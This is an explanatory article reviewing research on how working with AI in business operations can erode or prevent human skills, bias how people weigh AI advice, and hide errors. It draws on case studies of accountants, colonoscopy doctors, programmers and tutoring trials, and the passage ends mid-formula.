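# Deskilling, bias and blind spots when people work with AI in business operations

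## Three ways that working with AI can go wrong in business operations

Business operations are the recurring decisions that keep a firm running, such as how much stock to order, what price to charge, which applicants to interview and how to answer a customer who wants a refund. Firms now give part of this work to two different kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Predictive algorithms use past data to estimate a quantity, such as next week's demand for brake pads. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces text and can carry out tasks through other software. Usually a person works alongside the AI, and researchers in operations management, psychology and economics study how well the two do the job together.

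Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization, found real but uneven gains from generative AI. In customer support, live suggestions from an AI raised productivity and quality, most of all for less experienced workers, but experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. Researchers have also documented three kinds of harm, which can occur even while a firm's productivity rises. People lose skills or never gain them (deskilling), they weigh the AI's output in systematically wrong ways (bias), and some errors stay hidden from everyone (blind spots).

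AI use at work is widespread but mostly occasional. In August 2026, 53% of US employees told the polling firm Gallup that they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily (*Artificial Intelligence* indicator page). A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use reaches 44% in technology and 29% in finance. In November 2026, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. All of this is self-reported, and a planner whose ordering software contains a forecasting algorithm may not think of it as AI. Firms report more use than workers do: Merola and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms were using AI, though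 more than 80% saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Four arrangements

The possible failures depend on who acts and on what happens if the person does nothing. Engineers have long used scales to grade how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Four arrangements are enough for business operations.

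**The AI advises and a person decides.** *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, summarises a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on a meal delivery platform, where customer service agents received AI-generated suggestions while they chatted with customers. Agents with the suggestions responded faster and improved customers' mood more. But customers who had already dealt with a chatbot grew unhappy, because the agents' quick replies made them suspect that they were still talking to one.

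**The AI decides by default and a person may override it.** A person overrides the AI by replacing its price, order, forecast or decision with another. At a US chain of car-parts shops, an algorithm sets stock levels from a demand forecast, and Kesavan and colleagues tested what happens when staff may adjust the forecast first. If staff do nothing, the algorithm's figure stands. Garcia and colleagues, also in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, studied hotel managers who received recommended prices. A manager who did nothing kept the old price, so the recommendation was only advice. The two kinds of software may look much alike on the screen, but a distracted employee puts the AI's decision into effect only with the first kind.

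**A person supervises an AI agent.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with one on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The agent conducted standardised chats, less than a tenth of the total, and a worker was responsible for each one. The worker could watch the chat and step in at any time. Because workers could not watch everything, monitoring software also flagged chats that looked likely to fail, and the worker then took over and finished them. Chats became shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to those eligible for the agent. This type of work seems to be spreading. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that where firms deploy generative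 AI, professional and technical workers increasingly oversee a process they once carried out.

**The AI acts alone.** A logistics dispatcher used a voice chatbot to speak with truck drivers, and Xu and colleagues tested versions of it on more than 11,000 drivers. When an AI acts alone, people see the results afterwards if they check them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the human in this arrangement an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise take part.

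The phrase "human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person must approve, or can interrupt, what the AI does. Such an arrangement can involve less oversight than the phrase suggests. An agent that asks for approval only in preset cases runs unattended the rest of the time, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists disengaged users and "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of that design.

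### Deskilling, bias and blind spots

A planner who orders stock for a chain of shops might once have forecast demand herself, from past sales, planned promotions and the weather. If she then spends three years approving an AI's recommendations, her forecasts may be clearly worse than they used to be when the system fails for a week. This is deskilling, a fall in unassisted performance in someone who once had the skill, caused by relying on a machine. Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without the AI, and assisted performance is how well the same person does it with the AI. Assisted performance can rise while unassisted performance falls, and on an ordinary working day the firm observes only assisted performance. A junior colleague who joined after the system was introduced may never have learned to forecast. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because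 AI did the work through which a person would have learned it.

Now suppose that the planner forecasts as well as ever. A typing error in the data leads the AI to recommend ten times the usual order of umbrellas for a dry week, and she approves it. Acting on a wrong recommendation in this way is a commission error. If she misses a supplier's delay because the AI raised no alert, she has made an omission error. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

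How often she overrides the AI does not show which of these biases she has, if any. She may know that roadworks will close the street outside one shop on Monday. If the AI's inputs do not contain the closure, it is private information, and she is right to cut the order. To diagnose bias one has to know, case by case, whether the advice was good. (An AI's output can also be biased in the more familiar sense, for instance against a group of job applicants. The planner's bias lies in what she does with the output.)

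A blind spot is a class of errors that neither the AI, nor the person working with it, nor the firm's records are in a position to reveal. For example, a shop receives 40 bottles of sunscreen and sells the last one on Thursday. Before the week ends, another 25 customers look for it, find an empty shelf and leave. The AI estimates demand from sales, so it forecasts 40 for the following week. The planner compares the forecast with the 40 recorded sales and finds a perfect match, and the accounts show no loss because they don't record sales that never took place. A more skilled or more suspicious planner would do no better with the same figures, but someone who walked past the shelf on Friday would see that it was empty.

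Deskilling, bias and blind spots each need a different test. To detect deskilling, a firm has to take the AI away for a while and compare the planner's work with her own earlier record, or with the work of similar planners who never had the system. Bias shows up when the firm compares orders on which the AI's advice was right with orders on which it was wrong. Detecting a blind spot takes a measurement from outside the usual records, such as how many hours shelves stood empty. The harms can also make one another worse. A planner who can no longer forecast has little to check a recommendation against, and unrecorded lost sales make poor recommendations look accurate.

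### Person alone, AI alone, both together

To judge whether a person and an AI work well together, a study should report how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. Many studies don't measure the AI alone, so they can show that AI helped people but not whether the people improved on what the AI would have done without them.

Complementarity means that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace it to two sources in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. The person and the AI may have different information, as with the planner and her roadworks, or they may differ in what they can do with the same information. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data while people also saw a photograph of the house, and the pair did better than either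 alone.

A small invented example shows how a pair can fall short. The planner and the AI each face the same 100 orders, and an order counts as right if it lands close enough to true demand. Alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 85. Both are right on 60 of them, only the AI on 25, only the planner on 10, and neither on the last 5. Now she sees each recommendation before she decides. Where both were right she accepts it, and where both were wrong nothing saves the order, so everything turns on the 35 cases in between. Say she overrides the AI on 9 of the 25 orders that only it had right, and on 4 of the 10 that only she had right. The pair's score is the AI's score, minus her bad overrides, plus her good ones:

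85 − 9 + 4 = 80

The pair gets ten more orders right than the planner alone, but five fewer than the AI alone. A firm that compared only the planner's 70 with the pair's 80 would be right that the system improved on the planner, but it would not learn that her review made the AI's orders worse overall. Her knowledge could still help, because if she had overridden the AI only on the 10 orders where she knew better, the pair would have reached 95. The pair does better than the AI alone exactly when her good overrides outnumber her bad ones.

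### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. As with the planner's 80, the pairs on average did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large difference) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

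The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give examples from experiments with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, less than the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. The suggested explanation, which the experiments did not test directly, is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer over the AI's. If it is right, and a firm improves its forecasting algorithm until it outperforms the planners, their review may start to make the forecasts worse instead of better.

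A firm can draw only limited conclusions from the 2024 analysis. Most of the AI systems it covers predate the spread of generative AI. In more than 95% of them, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so the results apply mainly to AI that gives advice and much less to agents that people supervise. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single workplace. Finally, accuracy scores usually count all errors equally. A reviewer who lowers accuracy by a few points may still be worth having if she stops a rare order for far too much stock.

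The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching and data extraction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though that comparison cannot establish cause. Nearly all the results in these averages measure performance with AI assistance, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or the retention of skills.

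A person working with an AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, even when the AI is the stronger of the two. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and the language model GPT-4o got 71%, but people who could converse with the model outscored it. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply, and they did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The two sets also differ in their tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Still, an ordering system that gives a planner a number and a button to approve it looks much more like the second set.

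## How experienced workers lose skills they no longer practise

Deskilling means that a person's unassisted performance has fallen. Someone who works more slowly without a machine than with it has not necessarily lost any skill. Suppose the planner's ordering system fails for a week and she forecasts by hand, getting through 50 products a day instead of the usual 500. If she also managed 50 a day before the firm bought the system, and her forecasts are as accurate as they were then, she has not lost any skill. If she used to manage 80, or her forecasts used to be more accurate, she has probably lost some skill, unless demand has become harder to predict.

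Experienced workers who stop practising a task can lose different kinds of knowledge. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) separates declarative knowledge, such as what it means to write off an asset, from procedural knowledge, such as how to write one off. Workers may also keep both kinds and simply stop paying close attention. Their unassisted performance falls in either case, but they should be able to start paying attention again sooner than they could relearn forgotten tax law.

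Sociologists often use "deskilling" in an older sense that comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) and concerns the design of jobs. Braverman argued, as *Defending Marx and Braverman* summarises it, that employers gained control over labour by separating the planning of work from its execution. A retailer that moves its forecasting to a small team at head office and hires clerks to type in the orders has deskilled the job in this sense, even though nobody has forgotten anything. (Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial work, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025).) Deskilling as defined here means that a person becomes less able to do a job, even if the job itself, including its title and legal duties, has not changed.

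### Bainbridge's irony

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it goes back at least to Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. Designers automated the routine running of a plant and left a human operator to watch the system and, if it went wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and an operator who only watches gets no practice. Automation can therefore make the problem of human error worse.

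Manual and cognitive skills may not fade at the same rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study of airline automation by Casner and colleagues. It found that pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, but that they had become worse at cognitive tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The evidence on hand-flying is mixed, since a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann linked automation to poorer manual skills. The cognitive losses matter more for office work, because tasks such as preparing a tax report require little manual skill.

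### The accountants and the fixed-assets software

The most detailed account of deskilling in a business is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The paper uses invented names for the firm, which it calls AccComp, and for its staff and software. It uses the term "skill erosion" instead of "deskilling" to avoid confusion with Braverman's sense of that word.

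One of AccComp's services was managing its clients' fixed assets, which are things a company keeps and uses for years, such as buildings, cars and machines. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its life, a process called depreciation. The tax rules may allow a different schedule from the one in the company's accounts. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it write off 25% of the remaining value each year. In the first year it deducts €25,000 for tax, which is €15,000 more than in its accounts. In the second year it deducts €18,750, and the accumulated difference grows to €23,750. An accountant has to record this difference for every asset and carry it forward. If nobody does, the mismatch builds up for years and becomes very hard to trace.

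Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then installed a specialised program called FAMSyst. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. Updates kept it in line with changes in the tax law, and it could also show how it reached its results. Errors in the reports, once frequent, largely disappeared, and so did most of the tax authority's questions. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes the program as a non-AI system, so the case bears on AI by analogy. Like today's AI, the program took over a mental task and did it well.

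In 2015 senior managers replaced FAMSyst and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system, ConsoSyst, because they wanted all functions on one platform. (The researchers' 2018 report says the firm used FAMSyst for over a decade, but their fuller 2023 paper gives the dates as 2008 to 2015.) ConsoSyst had no functions specific to fixed assets, and the managers had not realised how much the accountants depended on FAMSyst. The accountants went back to doing the work in Excel. AccComp had appointed one accountant, the "key user", to follow the rules on fixed assets and teach the others, but this person disliked the decision to replace FAMSyst and soon left.

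Some months later the tax agency and several clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which FAMSyst had always recorded automatically. Amy, one of the accountants responsible, said that they "kind of didn't even know" it was doing so. The staff had forgotten both that the step existed and how to perform it, so they had lost declarative as well as procedural knowledge. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the FAMSyst report. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's vendor, who reconstructed the differences in Excel and produced correct reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without these corrections.

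The staff then had to relearn the work. They opened old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and extracted spreadsheets to work out how the program had calculated its figures. They read its manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp held workshops on example cases, sent accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and told them to write manuals. Training, once voluntary for everyone but the key user, became compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and one of them, Mary, no longer had to consult instructions all the time. The firm later tried again to automate the repetitive parts, but this time it expected each team to know the rules.

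### How reliance fed complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with a causal loop diagram, a tool from the study of complex systems that uses arrows to show how each factor raises or lowers another. A balancing loop counteracts a change, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it.

Accountants can lighten a burdensome task in two ways. They can do the work attentively, so that their skill grows and the task becomes easier, or they can hand it to software. Both are balancing loops, but the first is slow because learning takes time, while the second brings relief at once. In principle, accountants could do both by letting the program calculate and using the time saved to study what it was doing. Several people at AccComp thought automation ought to work this way.

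The deciding factor was complacency, which means assuming that all is well without knowing whether it is. The more smoothly FAMSyst ran, the less reason the accountants saw to stay involved, and three activities weakened.

| Activity | What it involves | What happened at AccComp |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | Following how depreciation is worked out and tracking the differences over time | Accountants rarely opened the display that explained the calculations |
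| Maintenance of competence | Keeping up with tax law and how to interpret it | The key user attended outside courses, while Amy often tuned out during the internal sessions |
| Assessment of output | Checking reports before they go to the tax office | Accountants submitted reports unexamined, and Mary pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax agency |

As they did less of each, the accountants forgot what they had known and did not learn what had changed. The task would now have been harder for them without the program, which made the program even more attractive. This first reinforcing loop operates within each individual, and a second operates across the firm. Because relying on the program saved time and improved results, managers saw no need to require training or test anyone's knowledge, and the accountants paid even less attention.

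There were no warning signs of either loop while FAMSyst was running. The task would have been increasingly difficult to do by hand, but nobody had to do it that way. Managers who checked saw correct reports and fewer complaints. Because the key user knew the rules, the situation may have looked safer than it was. The program's explanations also seem to have reassured the accountants, who hardly ever looked up the reasoning because they knew they could. Sue said years later that there had been no danger "because [FAMSyst] worked", which was true for as long as the firm kept it.

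This evidence comes from interviewees' memories. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across the problem by chance in November 2016, while interviewing 13 AccComp staff about automation in general, and by 2020 they had conducted 25 interviews with 16 people in and around the firm. Nobody had tested the accountants in 2008, so there is no measurement of how much skill they lost or when. Only four interviewees had experienced the erosion themselves. Two of them, Amy and Mary, had joined the department at about the time FAMSyst arrived and had never known fixed assets as deeply as Sue did. Part of their difficulty was therefore that they had never learned the skills in the first place (never-skilling), which the study's term "skill erosion" also covers. Tax rules also changed almost every year, so some of the knowledge the accountants lacked in 2015 did not exist in 2008. The study had no comparison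 group of accountants who had continued to do the work by hand.

This case shows convincingly that a firm can lose much of its ability to do work for which its staff are legally responsible, without its managers noticing for years. It also suggests a mechanism. Practising accountants who reviewed the loop model recognised the problem it describes, which makes the model plausible but does not test it. A single case cannot show how often automation has this effect, and in some workplaces it apparently does not. The 2018 report cites a study by Sayed in which staff using enterprise planning software did not lose skills, and another by Orellana in which workers' knowledge of the task declined but their knowledge of the software grew to compensate. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that skill loss is more likely when a machine removes manual work and no mental work replaces it.

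### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Medicine, unlike the accounting case, has data on how well people performed without the machine before and after they started using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers, so hospitals already use it to judge performance.

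Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

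Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, which occurred at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them.

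But the two groups of patients differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, still thinks the groups probably differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

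The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less for that reason alone. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which would have helped to settle this. Doctors inspect the bowel wall while they draw the instrument out, so a faster withdrawal gives them less time to see anything. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A change of habit would still count as deskilling if the AI had caused it, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge or perception.

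Another criticism, from Margondai and colleagues, is that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The main measure fell by almost the same proportion. Detection of advanced adenomas did hold steady, at about 6 per 100 examinations in both periods. If the doctors got worse, they seem to have got worse at finding the less dangerous growths, although advanced ones are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a modest change.

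The doctors' adenoma detection rate was lower with the AI switched on (25.3%) than it had been before they ever used AI (28.4%). A comparison limited to the later period would suggest that the AI helped, because the rate without it had fallen to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them have already become worse at working without it. But the lower rates could also have another cause. If the patients or the workload changed in a way that made adenomas harder to find, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, even if no doctor had lost any skill. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and three of the study's researchers described it as hypothesis-generating in a reply published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' letter in the same journal (2025). *AI lifts adenoma detection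 across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 American colonoscopies in which detection with AI rose whatever the doctor's skill, but that finding concerns performance with AI and leaves open whether doctors become worse without it.

A trial planned in advance has since tested the hypothesis and found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Instead of adenomas they counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them ended higher than they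 began and three lower. (The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, and showed no significant change once it had gone.)

The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting deskilling, but it does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. There was also less reason to expect deskilling among the experienced Norwegians, because the AI had never improved their detection. Some found its sounds and false alarms irritating, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are probably less likely to lose skills by using it. The trial's margin of error was also fairly wide,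 with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) that allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

A longer study in Japan also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection in the rooms without AI did not fall over the three years, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept getting better. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask some loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies leave open whether AI caused even the short-term drop in Poland, and they give no sign that experienced doctors lose the skill permanently. None followed people who had relied on a machine for nearly as long as AccComp's accountants had.

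### When a lost skill still matters

Losing a skill may do no harm if nobody needs it any more. People who drive automatic cars forget how to change gear, and few of them suffer for it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this, and add that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that a worker could spend learning a useful one. There is some evidence that earlier tools did less damage than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students whose teachers decide when to use a calculator are in a different position from accountants whose software does the whole job.

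Van de Sande and colleagues make the same argument about colonoscopy, calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about any growth that appears. They consider this harmful only if people lose the abilities they need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. At least three situations in business operations meet that condition.

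**The system is unavailable.** It may crash, or the firm may stop paying for it. At AccComp, managers removed a program that still worked. How much this harms the firm depends on how quickly it can get the skill from somewhere else. AccComp could hire the vendor's consultants, who still understood fixed assets, and its mistakes took months to come to light, which left time to correct them. A dispatcher who has to route forty lorries this afternoon does not have that time.

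Firms tend to automate routine work first and leave the exceptions to people. On Taobao, for instance, the AI agent handled standardised chats, and workers took over the ones that were going badly. Workers in this position get harder cases than before and have fewer easy ones to practise on, much like Bainbridge's plant operator. A planner may need her old forecasting skill only when a competitor closes or a new product has no sales history, and in those cases the algorithm has little data to work from either.

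Somebody has to check the AI's output, which takes less skill than doing the work, at least for some errors. A planner who can no longer produce a forecast might still see that one for ten times the usual number of umbrellas is absurd. Other errors take real knowledge to catch. An accountant who has forgotten that depreciation differences exist will not notice that a report leaves them out. Firms that make a person legally answerable for the AI's work assume that she could find such a mistake. AccComp's accountants held that responsibility for seven years without being able to meet it, which did the firm little harm because FAMSyst was so reliable. With a less reliable system, the same habits would have caused trouble much sooner.

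## Whether newcomers learn the job when AI does part of it

Part of Amy and Mary's trouble at AccComp in 2015 was never-skilling, because FAMSyst had done the work they would have learned from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling, because assessments that look for a decline assume that people were competent to begin with. A new planner has no earlier record, so a firm would have to compare her with similar newcomers who learned without the AI, which is impossible once every newcomer has it.

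Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish basic cognitive abilities from skills, which are learned behaviours that people acquire and improve through practice. Suppose a junior planner forecasts that a shop will sell 200 umbrellas, and it sells 320. She looks for the reason, finds that she forgot a festival on the Saturday, and checks the events calendar next time. If an AI had forecast 310 and she had approved it, the order would have been better, but she would have had no forecast of her own to compare with the sales, so she would have learned how accurate the AI was but nothing about her own judgment.

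AI could also speed up learning. The planner might ask the AI why it forecast 310, or notice after a few months that its forecasts always rise before a festival. Researchers have found both effects.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to learning on the job. Its 52 participants were programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

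The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (Cohen's d = 0.74, a measure much like Hedges' g; p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies. The AI did not make people significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so a manager who looked only at the finished code would have preferred the AI group, even though it learned less.

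Shen and Tamkin think that people learned from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. The errors in the group without AI were also more often about Trio itself, such as leaving out a keyword that its functions require, and fixing those requires understanding how the library works. The quiz gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when supervising AI-written code.

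From screen recordings, the researchers sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
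| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who sought explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. These groups are very small, though, and people chose their own way of working, so asking conceptual questions may not have caused the higher scores. People who found Trio easy may simply have had more patience for such questions.

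The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward. They earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than an employee who would need it again next week. They were also new to the library but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Someone in a first job has much more to learn and months to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which require even less of the programmer than a chat assistant does, to reduce learning further.

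### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and the AI group had an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant every solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and all participants worked on three more problems alone. The third trial used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions.

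| Trial | People analysed | Share solved alone: AI group / no-AI group | Share skipped: AI group / no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The first trial probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, everyone took a short screening test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

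There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so Liu and colleagues treat skipped problems as a sign that people had stopped trying. They suggest that an AI that answers in seconds changes a person's sense of how long a problem should take, and that working alone then feels harder than before. None of the trials tested this explanation directly. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had scored alike on the initial test, but people had again chosen how to use the AI.

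In the trials, people who skipped a short spell of practice did a little worse straight afterwards and, at least in reading, gave up more readily. This does not show that they failed to acquire a skill, because American adults had already encountered fractions and would not forget them in fifteen minutes. It is unknown whether the effect would build up over months at work or disappear by the next morning.

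Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) examined effort in more detail in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people put six objects in order by following five logical rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object. One group lost 0.1 points per request, another lost 0.18, and a third had no AI. In the final stage, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had lost 0.1 points per request took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had worked without AI.

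The researchers then asked what predicted how much each person improved. They measured "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spends working before first asking for help. Someone who thinks for 80 seconds of a 100-second puzzle and then asks for three positions has a solo share of 0.8. Someone who asks for a single position after 10 seconds has a solo share of 0.1, despite making fewer requests. Wu and colleagues estimated ability from accuracy and speed together, and their model comes to

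expected gain in ability = 0.668 − 0.531 × initial ability + 0.125 × solo share

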